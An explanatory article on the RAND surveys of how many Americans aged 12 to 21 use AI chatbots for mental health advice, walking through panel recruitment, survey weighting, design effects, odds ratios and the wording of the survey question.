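# The RAND survey on young people's use of AI chatbots for mental health advice (JAMA Pediatrics, June 2026)

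## The two surveys and the terms needed to read them

An estimated 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, have used an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot such as ChatGPT for mental health advice. The estimate comes from a survey that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran in November 2025. Much the same team surveyed the same age group in February and March of that year and estimated 13.1%, or about 5.4 million people. The researchers asked about getting advice or help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry or nervous (the later survey added "stressed"), and they labeled this "mental health advice".

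The 19.2% figure appears in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, which JAMA Pediatrics published on June 1, 2026. Ryan McBain, the lead author, is a senior policy researcher at RAND. RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), lists thirteen authors: seven from RAND, three from Harvard Medical School, and one each from the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, the MIT Media Lab and the Brown University School of Public Health. The National Institute of Mental Health, a US federal agency, funded the study. According to RAND, the Gates Foundation sponsors the standing group of young survey takers from which the respondents came. The account of the paper below draws on its abstract, the press release and press reports.

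The 13.1% figure had come out almost seven months earlier, on November 7, 2025, in JAMA Network Open, an open-access journal from the same publisher. It appeared in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), a research letter, or short report, by McBain, Bozick and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know how many young people were asking chatbots for help, because chatbots had spread quickly among them at a time when 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and 40% of those adolescents got no mental health care. Co-author Ateev Mehrotra said in a press release from Brown University School of Public Health, *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), that as far as the team knew, nobody had measured this before. The National Institute of Mental Health supported this survey too, and twelve of the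 thirteen authors on RAND's 2026 paper had also co-written the earlier letter.

Press accounts disagree about who led the research. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, an interview for the Harvard Gazette, credits Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School with leading the 2026 study, while Brown University School of Public Health credits Jonathan Cantor of RAND with leading the earlier one. McBain is listed first on both papers. Cantor and Yu are listed last on the 2025 letter, where medical papers often put senior researchers, which may explain the discrepancy. Powell also wrongly gives the study 1,727 participants, which is the number of people RAND invited. *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), a report on the news site of the managed-care journal AJMC, correctly states that 1,009 completed the survey.

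Both surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that each questioned a group of people at one point in time. The researchers did not follow the same teenagers from spring to autumn. The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% is therefore a difference between two estimates, each with its own error. Judging that difference requires a few terms from survey statistics. The examples use an imaginary town and school.

### Panels and weights

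A probability panel is a standing group of survey takers recruited by random selection from a list covering the population. For example, in a town of 10,000 homes, a polling firm might draw 500 addresses at random and write to each, asking someone there to answer occasional online surveys. Every home has the same 1 in 20 chance of getting the letter. The people who agree form the panel, and the firm can survey them repeatedly. If the firm instead advertised on social media and took whoever clicked, it would have an opt-in sample and could not calculate any given resident's chance of being included.

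Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative panel. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* points out that the chance of selecting an address is known, but the chance that the person living there will join the panel, or answer surveys after joining, is not. If 100 of the 500 homes say yes, the people in them may be those with time to spare or opinions they like to share. Pew compared the answers of US adults with official statistics on 28 subjects and found that probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and opt-in samples by 5.8. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join panels are also more likely to vote. Pew's test covered adults and had nothing to do with chatbots, so it's a loose guide to how far a panel of teenagers might be off on a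 private matter. It is still a good reason to prefer a panel like RAND's, which recruits by address, to a poll of volunteers.

A survey weight is the number of people each respondent stands for. Suppose 1,500 people aged 12 to 21 live in the town, 900 of them under 18 and 600 of them 18 or over. A survey gets answers from 90 of the younger group and 20 of the older. Each younger respondent then has a weight of 10 (900 divided by 90) and each older one has a weight of 30 (600 divided by 20). Say that 9 of the younger respondents and 8 of the older ones have asked a chatbot for advice. Without weights, that is 17 out of 110, or 15.5%. With weights, it is (9 × 10) + (8 × 30) = 330 people out of 1,500, or 22%. The weighted figure is the better estimate for the town because the survey has too few respondents from the older group, where asking a chatbot for advice is more common.

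*Weighting*, a tutorial from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on its national health examination survey, describes three steps for calculating real weights: start with one divided by each person's chance of selection, adjust for people who did not respond, then scale each group to match census totals. The correction can be large. In the 2015–2016 round of that survey, weighting lowered the estimated share of Hispanic adults with high blood pressure from 33.4% to 23.1%.

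In the 2026 paper, McBain and colleagues weight their 1,009 respondents to a population of 42,825,655, so each respondent represents about 42,400 young people on average. The 8.2 million is the sum of the weights of everyone who said yes. It expresses the 19.2% as a number of people, so it is just as uncertain and isn't additional evidence. Weighting can bring a group up to its proper size when too few of its members answered, but it can't correct for differences between those who answered and the rest of the group. If the 18-year-olds who join panels use chatbots differently from other 18-year-olds, giving them larger weights increases the effect of that difference on the estimate.

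### How precise an estimate is

In the town, a single older respondent who switches from no to yes moves the result by 2 percentage points (30 people out of 1,500), while a younger one moves it by two-thirds of a point. Because these unequal weights make the result depend heavily on the 20 older respondents, the estimate would vary more from one such survey to the next than if all 110 answers counted equally. Variance measures this variation. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

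Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give the most common shortcut, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish that needs nothing except the weights:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ average weight)²

The formula gives 1.32 for the town. Dividing the 110 respondents by 1.32 gives an effective sample size of about 83, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 83 people. If everyone had the same weight, the formula would give 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 110.

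The shortcut is rough and can be badly wrong. Zipf and Valliant describe a sample of mental health organizations in which Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.3, while a formula that also uses the quantity under study (spending, in this case) gives 0.7. A value below 1 means that the sample was more precise than a simple random one, so the two formulas lead to opposite conclusions about its precision. A design effect also applies only to a particular estimate, so two questions in the same survey can have quite different ones. These problems are relevant to the RAND work because 147 respondents aged 18 to 21 in the early 2025 survey represented 37% of the whole population, much like the 20 older respondents in the town.

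A confidence interval expresses the variance of an estimate as a range around it. Suppose a simple random sample of 400 people answers a question and 20% say yes. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 16.1% to 23.9%. With a design effect of 1.6, a survey of 400 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 250, and the interval widens to between 15.0% and 25.0%.

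The 95% describes how often the procedure works. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates* explains that if researchers drew repeated samples from the same population and computed an interval from each, they could expect 95% of those intervals to contain the true value. Nobody can tell whether a particular interval does. The calculation covers only sampling error, which comes from who happened to be in the sample. If a tenth of the teenagers who had confided in a chatbot did not admit it, the estimate would be too low, and the interval would not account for that error.

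In the abstract of the 2026 paper, McBain and colleagues give confidence intervals for their comparisons between groups of young people, but not for the 19.2%. A reader with only the abstract has to assume a design effect to estimate the missing interval.

### Odds, and two ways to state a change

The comparisons between groups are given as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. A probability is the number of people who did something divided by everyone in the group, while the odds are that same number divided by those who didn't do it. If 2 of the 10 boys in a class have asked a chatbot for advice, the probability is 20% and the odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25. If 4 of the 10 girls have, the probability is 40% and the odds are 4 to 6, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7, even though the girls are only twice as likely as the boys to have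 asked.

An odds ratio above 1 always overstates the ratio of probabilities, and the two are close only when the outcome is rare (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020, *What's the Risk*). Something that one young person in five has done is not rare. Researchers sometimes confuse the two ratios. George and colleagues cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynecology, 26% of which presented odds ratios as if they were ratios of probabilities.

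RAND's odds ratios are also adjusted, which means that a statistical model (logistic regression) held other recorded characteristics constant. If the girls in the class were older than the boys on average, age might account for part of the gap between them, so the adjustment in effect compares girls with boys of the same age. It can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1, such as 0.8 to 3.1 for an adjusted odds ratio of 1.6, leaves open the possibility that the two groups don't differ.

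A rise in a percentage can be described in two ways that are easily confused. If membership of a school's chess club goes from 10% of pupils to 15%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, which is the difference between the two percentages. It has also risen by 50%, because 5 is half of 10, and this is the relative change. Both descriptions are correct, but the relative change sounds far more dramatic. In the chatbot surveys, the difference is 6.1 percentage points, and the "more than 40%" in RAND's press release is the relative change. AJMC reported the rise as "a 6.1% increase", but it should have said 6.1 percentage points. A 6.1% increase would have brought the earlier figure only to 13.9%.

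## Who was surveyed and how the sample was weighted

For the November 2025 survey, RAND invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21, and 1,009 (58.4%) completed it, according to AJMC. For the early 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues contacted 2,125 people, and 1,058 (49.8%) responded. Everyone contacted already belonged to a standing panel, so neither percentage accounts for the earlier steps of selection into the panels.

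RAND calls the November panel the American Youth Panel in its press release, while AJMC and Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026) call it the American Life Panel, which is RAND's long-running panel of adults. The two names almost certainly refer to the same young people, though "American Youth Panel" is more precise. A RAND press release that appears in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* describes the youth panel as "a subset of the American Life Panel", and RAND tells parents in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that their children aged 12 to 17 can join the American Life Panel.

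The early 2025 survey also drew on a second panel. McBain and colleagues name the American Life Panel and KnowledgePanel, which belongs to the polling company Ipsos. *Measuring Adolescent Use of AI For Mental Health Support* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), based on an interview with Jonathan Cantor, mentions only the American Youth Panel, which was too small to supply the whole sample. It had 1,138 members in the first half of 2025, according to *Students Lose Interest in Math* (Schwartz, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), so even if RAND contacted all of them, nearly 1,000 of the 2,125 people must have come from elsewhere. The main text of the 2025 letter doesn't give the number from each panel. RAND was recruiting another 1,000 young people that spring and now puts the American Youth Panel at roughly 2,000 members, enough for all 1,727 invitations in November. The change of panels is one reason for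 caution about the rise between the surveys.

### From an address to a panel

In an appendix to their report on boredom in math lessons, which used the youth panel's first survey, Schwartz and colleagues explain how RAND built the panel. In 2024 RAND wanted households with someone aged 12 to 21, but most letters sent to random addresses would have reached homes with nobody that age. It therefore used a list from Marketing Systems Group, which starts with the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses and adds information from public records, consumer surveys and other databases. The list included only homes where at least two of these sources indicated a resident of the right age.

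RAND drew 13,000 addresses at random from this list in each of five areas: California, Florida, New York, Texas and the rest of the country. The Gates Foundation, which pays for the panel, wanted separate results for the four states. Each of the 65,000 homes got a letter inviting one adult to join the American Life Panel, with a personal enrollment code and a $2 bill visible through a window in the envelope. Of the adults invited, 5,014 (7.7%) joined online. Of these, 463 were aged 18 to 21 and were added directly to the youth panel. Another 1,382 were older and had a child aged 12 to 17 at home.

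RAND recruited minors by sending their parents a web survey and asking them at the end to enroll their children. Parents could let RAND contact the child directly for every survey ("green light"), ask to read a description and approve each survey separately ("yellow light"), or refuse ("red light"). RAND then invited 1,026 children whose parents had agreed, including some whose parents were already in the American Life Panel, and 631 joined. Members get surveys by email or text message and earn $10 to $20 for each one they complete.

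The youth recruitment drive still used random selection, but from a narrower list than the phrase "nationally representative" might suggest. RAND tells prospective members in its FAQ that it picked their address from a list of all US addresses, but in this drive, families with little record in commercial and public databases had no chance of getting a letter. The limit of one adult per household also makes it harder for a 19-year-old who lives with their parents to join, since a parent may take the only place.

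Some of the parents who were already members of RAND's adult panel may not have been randomly selected. In 2017, RAND listed several nonrandom ways people joined the panel, including referral by other respondents, but Schwartz and colleagues say the current panel was recruited through random phone dialing and mailed invitations. Only 346 existing members had a child of the right age in spring 2024, so any effect on the youth panel is probably small.

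### Response counted from the first letter

The 58.4% completion rate excludes people who ignored the letter inviting them to join the panel. Young adults from the 2024 recruitment drive had to join the panel and then complete the survey, so their combined response rate was about 4.5% (7.7% joining × 58.4% completing).

Recruiting adolescents took two more steps. RAND had 1,728 parents to ask (1,382 new members and 346 existing ones). The 1,026 children it invited came from at most 1,026 (59%) of those parents, since some may have enrolled two children. About 61.5% of the invited children joined. For newly recruited families, multiplying the rates at every step gives an overall rate of about 1.6% (7.7% × 59% × 61.5% × 58.4%).

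These figures are rough. They are based on 2024 recruitment rates, but the panel nearly doubled in 2025. They also depend on the assumption that adolescents and young adults were equally likely to complete the November survey. The 7.7% is imperfect too, because some of the 65,000 homes surely had nobody of the right age to recruit. But the true rate is very likely in the single digits.

In this kind of research, the cumulative response rate, which counts from recruitment, is normally much lower than the completion rate. A survey of 1,009 teenagers that the American Press Institute reported on in February 2026 had a completion rate of 44.4% and a cumulative response rate of 8.6%. For another survey of teenagers, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports rates of 47.2% and 11.7%. *Menthol tobacco use is correlated with mental health symptoms*, which followed adults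 aged 18 to 34 on KnowledgePanel from 2011 to 2014, had response rates of 29% to 55% and cumulative rates of 4% to 7%.

The 58.4% and 49.8% figures indicate how many panel members dropped out at the final stage, perhaps because of the topic. Neither is comparable with the response rate of a survey that approaches strangers.

### What parents' consent may do to the answers

Parents decide whether adolescents can take part, and other panels lose many potential members at this step. For the University of Southern California's panel, 52% of 1,708 adults agreed to let at least one teenager be invited, 20% refused, and 20% wanted more information first (USC, 2026).

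The chatbot questions were more likely part of a stand-alone survey than of one of RAND's shared "omnibus" surveys, in which outside researchers buy a few questions each. RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* excludes questions about mental health conditions from youth omnibus surveys. Population Association of America's *Add Survey Questions to RAND's Youth and Parent Panels* (2025) advertised an omnibus survey for October 2025 that closely resembled the November survey, with 1,000 young respondents, but it ruled out questions about personal health conditions. Researchers may be able to ask about mental health conditions in a stand-alone survey, with approval from an ethics board and additional parental consent for minors. Some parents therefore probably knew the subject before their child saw the survey. NORC also checks with parents again before it sends teenagers anything sensitive.

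Asking parents for permission could affect the results in two ways. First, the parents who refuse may differ from those who agree. A parent whose daughter is struggling might not want a stranger asking her about it, or might want someone to look into the problem, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Second, a 13-year-old who knows that a parent approved the survey may worry that the parent will see the answers. Most of the users in the November survey said they had told nobody about asking a chatbot for advice, and people tend to underreport things they keep secret.

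To reduce this worry, RAND promises to keep answers confidential, lets respondents skip questions, and holds a federal certificate that allows it to refuse to disclose identifying information even under a court subpoena. Young people can also answer on their own phones. Consent seems more likely to lower the reported figure for adolescents than to raise it, but that is a guess. People aged 18 to 21 don't need anyone's permission, so any such effect would also exaggerate the difference between them and younger respondents.

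### Turning answers into a national estimate

In RAND's 2024 survey, 57.7% of the 724 respondents were female, compared with 48.7% of the population aged 12 to 21. According to the survey's documentation, Schwartz and colleagues corrected this by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights to match one characteristic at a time. It might first scale the weights so that the sexes are in the right proportion, then do the same for race and ethnicity. The second adjustment slightly upsets the first, so the procedure repeats the adjustments until all the proportions settle. Within groups defined by school enrollment, the researchers matched the sample to the population on sex, race or ethnicity, and whether the person was born in the United States. They took the population figures from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey.

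Raking can give a few respondents very large weights, so the researchers capped the weights at the 95th percentile and spread the excess over the other respondents. The design effect after this was a modest 1.26. Capping is probably why the weighted sample still missed some targets. Black respondents made up 9.5% of the sample before weighting and 11.5% after, compared with 13.4% of the population. Weighting moved the share of people born abroad further from its 7.4% target, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

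Ipsos also uses raking for KnowledgePanel, with targets that come mainly from government population surveys.

In the early 2025 survey, the biggest weighting correction was for age. The table's counts come from the 2025 letter, and its last column is the weighted total divided by the number of respondents.

| Age | Respondents | Share of respondents | Weighted total | Share of weighted total | People per respondent |
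|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 | 434 | 41.0% | 12.3 million | 30.0% | 28,400 |
| 15–17 | 477 | 45.1% | 13.6 million | 33.0% | 28,500 |
| 18–21 | 147 | 13.9% | 15.2 million | 37.0% | 103,500 |

Each respondent aged 18 to 21 counted for more than three and a half times as much as a younger one. This weighting affects the national estimate because 22.2% of the older group had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The group makes up 37% of the population, so it accounts for 8.2 of the estimate's 13.1 percentage points, but 22.2% of its 147 respondents is only 32 or 33 people. The other 4.9 points come from the 911 respondents under 18, which implies a rate of about 7.8%, or roughly 71 people.

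Assuming everyone within an age group had the same weight, about 9.8% of respondents had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and weighting raised the estimate to 13.1%. Each older user adds a quarter of a percentage point to that estimate. If five of them had answered no, it would have been about 11.8%. McBain and colleagues advise caution about findings for the older age group.

Kish's formula estimates the precision lost to unequal weights. The average weight is about 38,900, and the standard deviation is about 25,900, counting only the differences between age groups. The standard deviation divided by the average is 0.667. Squaring that gives 0.445, and adding 1 gives a design effect of about 1.45. The 1,058 respondents therefore provide about as much precision as a simple random sample of 730. Any variation in weights within the age groups would raise the design effect.

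Even 1.45 is probably too low for this particular question. Kish's formula takes no account of the answers, and here the group with the largest weights is also the one whose answers vary most. (A yes-or-no answer varies more in a group where 22% say yes than in one where 8% do.) Working out the variance separately for the two groups and adding the results gives:

0.63² × 0.078 × 0.922 ÷ 911 + 0.37² × 0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 147 ≈ 0.000192

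A simple random sample of 1,058 people with the same overall rate would have a variance of 0.131 × 0.869 ÷ 1,058, or about 0.000108. The variance of the survey's estimate is about 1.8 times that, so the effective sample size is about 590. The 147 older respondents account for about 84% of the survey estimate's variance, so surveying a few hundred more people under 18 would hardly have improved the estimate.

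The November sample seems to have been better balanced by age. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, McBain and colleagues report a median age of 17, with the middle half of respondents between 15 and 18. These figures look unweighted, because the middle half of a population spread evenly over ages 12 to 21 would run from about 14 to 19. If so, at least a quarter of the 1,009 respondents, or about 250 people, were 18 or older. Weighting this group up from a quarter to 37% of the sample would increase the variance by less than 10%.

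Other weighting adjustments could reduce precision more. RAND sent four-fifths of its 2024 letters to four states that have about a third of the US population. A sample split in the same proportions would have a design effect of about 2.4 if the researchers weighted the states to match their true shares of the population. The 2024 weights had no target for state or region, and the abstract of the 2026 paper doesn't list what the November weights adjusted for.

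The abstract allows an indirect check because it gives an adjusted odds ratio for females compared with males of 2.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.36 to 3.23. A simple random sample of 1,009 people, half of them female, would have given an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.9. The published interval implies a variance about 1.8 times as large. Some of the extra variance comes from adjusting for other characteristics, and the design effect for the overall percentage could differ, so 1.8 is only a rough guide.

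Two surveys of teenagers have design effects in the same range. The American Press Institute's survey of 1,009 teenagers has a margin of error of 4.3 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 3.3 points for 1,458 teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025, which implies about 1.7. A design effect as low as the 1.26 of RAND's 2024 survey would be better than expected.

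Cost helps explain why the samples aren't larger. RAND lists a price of $52,000 for a five-minute survey of 1,000 young people, compared with $19,500 for the same number of adults.

### Who the weights can't speak for

McBain and colleagues state in the 2025 letter that their results apply only to English speakers with internet access. The abstract of the 2026 paper doesn't include this restriction, and AJMC doesn't list it among the paper's limitations. Both limits probably still apply. RAND conducts all its panel surveys online, and Schwartz and colleagues describe the panel as a sample of English-speaking young people and their 2024 survey as English-only. Unless RAND added a translation during 2025, the November survey was also only in English.

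Both limits can be avoided. According to *American Life Panel (ALP)*, an entry in ICPSR's social science data archive, the adult panel accepts both English and Spanish speakers, and RAND provides computers and internet service to members who could not otherwise take part. Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers was also available in Spanish.

Weighting can hide this kind of gap. If a survey has too few Hispanic respondents, raking gives more weight to those it has, so the English speakers among them also represent teenagers who speak only Spanish. But the effect on the national figure is probably small. Even if the November survey missed 5% of young people and none of them had ever asked a chatbot for advice, the figure would fall only from 19.2% to 18.2%.

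The two surveys are also weighted to different population totals, 41.1 million people in early 2025 and 42.8 million in November. The population of this age group can't have grown by 4% in nine months, so the researchers must have used different population figures or defined the population differently. The larger total doesn't affect the percentages, but it accounts for about 0.2 million of the increase from 5.4 million to 8.2 million users.

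Nonresponse is the more serious objection, and the researchers acknowledge it for both surveys. In *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, Caughey and colleagues (2020) argue that weights can reduce both bias and variance but rest on assumptions about who fails to respond. Here, the assumption is roughly that 16-year-old white girls who took the survey are as likely to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice as those who didn't take it.

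The estimate depends much more on this assumption because the cumulative response rate is low. Suppose that 15% of the people who didn't answer used chatbots this way. If that group includes only the panel members who didn't complete the November survey, the correct figure would be 17.5% instead of 19.2%. If it includes everyone who dropped out at any point since the first letter, the figure would be just over 15%.

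The estimates could plausibly be too high or too low. People who sign up for online surveys and answer them by text message may be more comfortable with technology than average, and so more likely to use chatbots. But teenagers who are struggling may have little patience for questionnaires. Pew's comparison of adult panels with official statistics offers some reassurance that a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean large errors, although no official statistics exist for what these surveys measured.

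Better weights would help a little. CDC researchers tested this on a follow-up to the agency's National Health Interview Survey, where they already had a lot of information about the people who didn't respond the second time. They used this information to predict who would respond, and added the prediction to the characteristics used in the raking. This reduced the total bias across a broad set of measures by 4.7% more than weights without the prediction. RAND could try something similar for panel members who skipped the November survey, because it has their answers to the questionnaire they filled in when they joined. For the families who never answered the letter, RAND has little information beyond what is attached to their address.

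## What the young people were asked and what they answered

The 19.2% is based on one yes-or-no question. RAND's press release and AJMC's description of the questionnaire suggest that the question was roughly whether respondents had ever used an AI chatbot for advice or help when they were feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The researchers first told them that ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI all counted as AI chatbots. They also asked how often users sought such advice, how helpful it was, and whether they had told anyone.

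The question itself probably didn't use the phrase "mental health advice", which is the researchers' label. Both RAND and KPRC Click2Houston, a Houston television station whose *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) covers the paper in detail, describe the November question in terms of the four feelings. AJMC writes that the survey asked about "mental health advice", but it is most likely repeating the label. The wording could change the answers, because a 13-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to stop being angry with her brother would say yes to a question about feelings but might well say no to one about mental health.

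### The parts of the question

"Ever" means that a single use at any time is enough. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so for most respondents the question covered about three years. A 20-year-old who asked for advice once, after a breakup in 2023, counts as a user in the November survey and in every later survey that she answers accurately. In the paper, as quoted by KPRC Click2Houston, McBain and colleagues estimate how many young people "have ever used" a chatbot this way "as of 2025".

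Much of the coverage is less careful about when this use happened. The title of HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) is in the present tense, and AJMC writes that young people "now seek" such advice. Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports that 19.2% used chatbots for this purpose "in 2025". The survey supports none of these wordings, because some who said yes may have last asked a chatbot for such advice in 2023 or 2024.

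Of the five examples of an AI chatbot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are general assistants, My AI is part of a messaging app, and Character.AI lets people talk to invented personalities. Naming them probably helped respondents remember what they had used, since someone who thinks of My AI as just a part of Snapchat might not otherwise have counted it. The list was also open-ended, so a chatbot built to provide therapy would count too. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out that the survey didn't separate therapy chatbots from general-purpose ones. In the interview with Powell, co-author Hao Yu says that general models were not designed to give mental health advice and wants specialized ones to develop faster, but acknowledges that people worry about the quality and safety of those as well.

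The phrase "advice or help" limits the question to people who wanted something from the chatbot. It clearly covers asking for ways to calm down. It covers venting less clearly, and someone who chats for company might reasonably answer no.

The four feelings make the question very broad. In their 2025 letter, McBain and colleagues explain that they chose plain words for common emotional states associated with mental health needs, so that respondents as young as 12 would understand them. A more clinical question would have missed the many 12-year-olds who don't know what an anxiety disorder is, and young people who are struggling but wouldn't describe their trouble as a mental health problem.

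But practically everyone feels sad, angry, nervous or stressed at times, so these words exclude hardly anybody. Clinical symptoms are much less common. In the Teen National Health Interview Survey, a federal survey that questioned 12- to 17-year-olds directly in 2021 and 2022, 21% reported symptoms of anxiety in the past two weeks and 17% reported symptoms of depression, according to *Recent Trends in Mental Health and Substance Use Concerns Among Adolescents*, a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. RAND's question also applied to adolescents without such symptoms, such as someone upset about losing a soccer match.

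The list also leaves out feeling lonely, ashamed or numb, and having trouble sleeping or eating. A teenager with one of these problems would have to decide whether it was close enough to "sad" or "stressed".

### Four borderline cases

Suppose a 16-year-old once asked Gemini how to calm down before a chemistry exam. She should say yes, because she was nervous, she wanted advice, and once is enough. It is less clear what she should say if she asked Gemini to explain the chemistry. The question is about help *when* feeling stressed and doesn't require the help to be *about* the stress, so read literally, it covers a lot of homework help.

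Most respondents probably understood what the researchers meant, but the "no" group is so large that even rare misreadings would noticeably raise the "yes" figure. If one in fifty of the people who should have said no took the question literally and said yes, they would account for about 1.6 of the 19.2 percentage points.

A 19-year-old who talks to ChatGPT every night about her depression should also answer yes, and she counts the same as the exam taker in the headline figure. The follow-up question on frequency would distinguish the two, since she would choose "daily or almost daily". It would not distinguish her from someone who asks for a breathing exercise every night because school makes him tense.

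Role-play is harder to classify. A lonely 14-year-old might have spent an evening in a story with a character on Character.AI. The service is on the researchers' list, but he didn't ask for advice and loneliness isn't one of the four feelings, so he could truthfully answer no. He could also truthfully answer yes if he was sad and the character comforted him.

This kind of use worries some experts most. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that people form their most intense attachments between their early teens and early twenties, and that chatbots should never pretend to care about a user. Advisory Board includes her comments in its summary of the RAND findings, but a question about "advice or help" may miss many of the young people she has in mind.

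The last case is a girl who types "why am I always sad" into a search engine and reads the AI-written answer above the links. Strictly, she should say no, because she hasn't used a chatbot. But she might say yes, because Google produces such answers with its Gemini models and "Google Gemini" was one of the examples. She might also not know that an AI wrote the answer.

The 19.2% could be too high if some respondents counted homework and search answers, or too low if some left out role-play and feelings the question didn't list. The published results don't show which effect is larger. The researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking a few dozen teenagers to say in their own words what they thought the question meant.

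### What a yes doesn't reveal

According to Psychiatric News Alert, the researchers did not ask about diagnoses or specific chatbots, and they did not assess the quality of the advice. AJMC reports that they also did not ask respondents to describe their conversations. McBain and colleagues had already listed most of these gaps as limitations of the early 2025 survey. The November survey added a question about telling others but did not address those limitations.

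The survey did not include diagnoses or a measure of symptoms, so the 8.2 million users could be mostly young people with ordinary worries or could include a large share who are seriously ill. This limits what the survey can contribute to the policy debate that followed it. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded to the study with six proposals for Congress, which Advisory Board lists. One is that chatbots used for mental health support should recognize signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, and direct the user to hotlines and human care. That may be a sensible rule regardless of how many users it would affect, but the survey can't distinguish between 1% of users (about 82,000 people) and 20% (about 1.6 million) having raised suicidal thoughts with a chatbot.

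Knowing which chatbot people used would also help, because safeguards differ between companies and change with new versions of a product. Someone who answered yes in November 2025 could have used an older version of ChatGPT, a Character.AI persona or an app designed by psychologists. Yu told Powell that young people have attempted suicide after talking with AI about their mental health, and that there is little evidence on whether AI companies have kept their promises to install safeguards.

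The survey also does not show whether chatbots replaced other care. The researchers asked all respondents whether they had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, but not whether a chatbot had led them to seek or avoid care. Someone who quit therapy because ChatGPT was free could give the same answers to all the questions the researchers are known to have asked as someone who used it between weekly therapy sessions.

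McBain and colleagues suggest that regular use may mean chatbots are "filling a gap" in emotional or psychological support. To test that, they would need to know which users had wanted other help and failed to get it. In the federal survey that KFF analyzed, 20% of adolescents said they had gone without therapy they needed because of cost, fear of what others would think, or not knowing how to get help. If RAND asked its panel a similar question, it could check whether young people who went without therapy are more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice.

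### How often, how helpful and who knew

The table gives the follow-up answers as KPRC Click2Houston reports them. The last two columns are calculated by applying those percentages to the estimated 8.2 million users. The "less than monthly" row is the remainder.

| Answer | Share of users | Share of everyone aged 12–21 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often** | | | |
| Daily or almost daily | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.5 million |
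| Weekly | 10.8% | 2.1% | 0.9 million |
| Monthly | 26.3% | 5.0% | 2.2 million |
| Less than monthly | 57.2% | 11.0% | 4.7 million |
| **How helpful** | | | |
| Very helpful | 25.0% | 4.8% | 2.1 million |
| Somewhat helpful | 66.7% | 12.8% | 5.5 million |
| Not helpful | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.7 million |
| **Whom they told** | | | |
| No one | 63.3% | 12.1% | 5.2 million |
| A friend | 28.0% | 5.4% | 2.3 million |
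| A trusted adult | 16.4% | 3.1% | 1.3 million |

These percentages are less precise than the 19.2% because they are based only on users. 19.2% of the 1,009 respondents would be about 194 people, though the actual number of users may be somewhat lower because older respondents seem to be underrepresented. Of 194 users, the 8.3% who found the advice unhelpful would be about 16 people, and the 5.8% who asked daily or almost daily would be about 11.

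With the rough design effect of 1.8 estimated earlier, 194 users give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 108. The 95% confidence interval for the 63.3% who told no one would be about 54% to 72%, so it's fairly safe to say that most users hadn't told anyone. The interval for those who asked for advice at least monthly would be about 33% to 52%.

KPRC Click2Houston describes the 26.3% as using chatbots "at least once a month" and the 10.8% as using them "at least weekly". These groups must be separate, even though the wording implies that the first includes the second, because the three frequency groups add up to the 42.8% whom McBain and colleagues report as asking at least monthly, apart from a 0.1-point rounding difference.

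The 42.8% is a share of users. Among all young people, 8.2% asked at least monthly (the paper's "1 in 12") and about 3.2% asked at least weekly. For anyone concerned about young people coming to depend on chatbots, these figures are more useful than the 19.2%, because more than half of that group asked less than once a month.

It isn't obvious how someone whose use had changed should answer the frequency question. Someone who talked to a chatbot every day for two weeks after a death in the family, and never again, might choose "daily" to describe those two weeks, or a much lower option because they had since stopped. In the early survey, the options below monthly were "hardly ever" and "never", according to a chart in the 2025 letter by McBain and colleagues. If RAND kept those options in November, the 57.2% would be a mix of people who had tried it once, did it a few times a year or had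 given it up.

Among young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice, 91.7% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, but only a quarter called it very helpful. The researchers report three possible answers. Two are favorable, and none is neutral or lets a user say that the advice did harm. A user who found the tips obvious but harmless would probably pick "somewhat helpful", and a user who usually got good advice but once got dangerous advice might pick it too.

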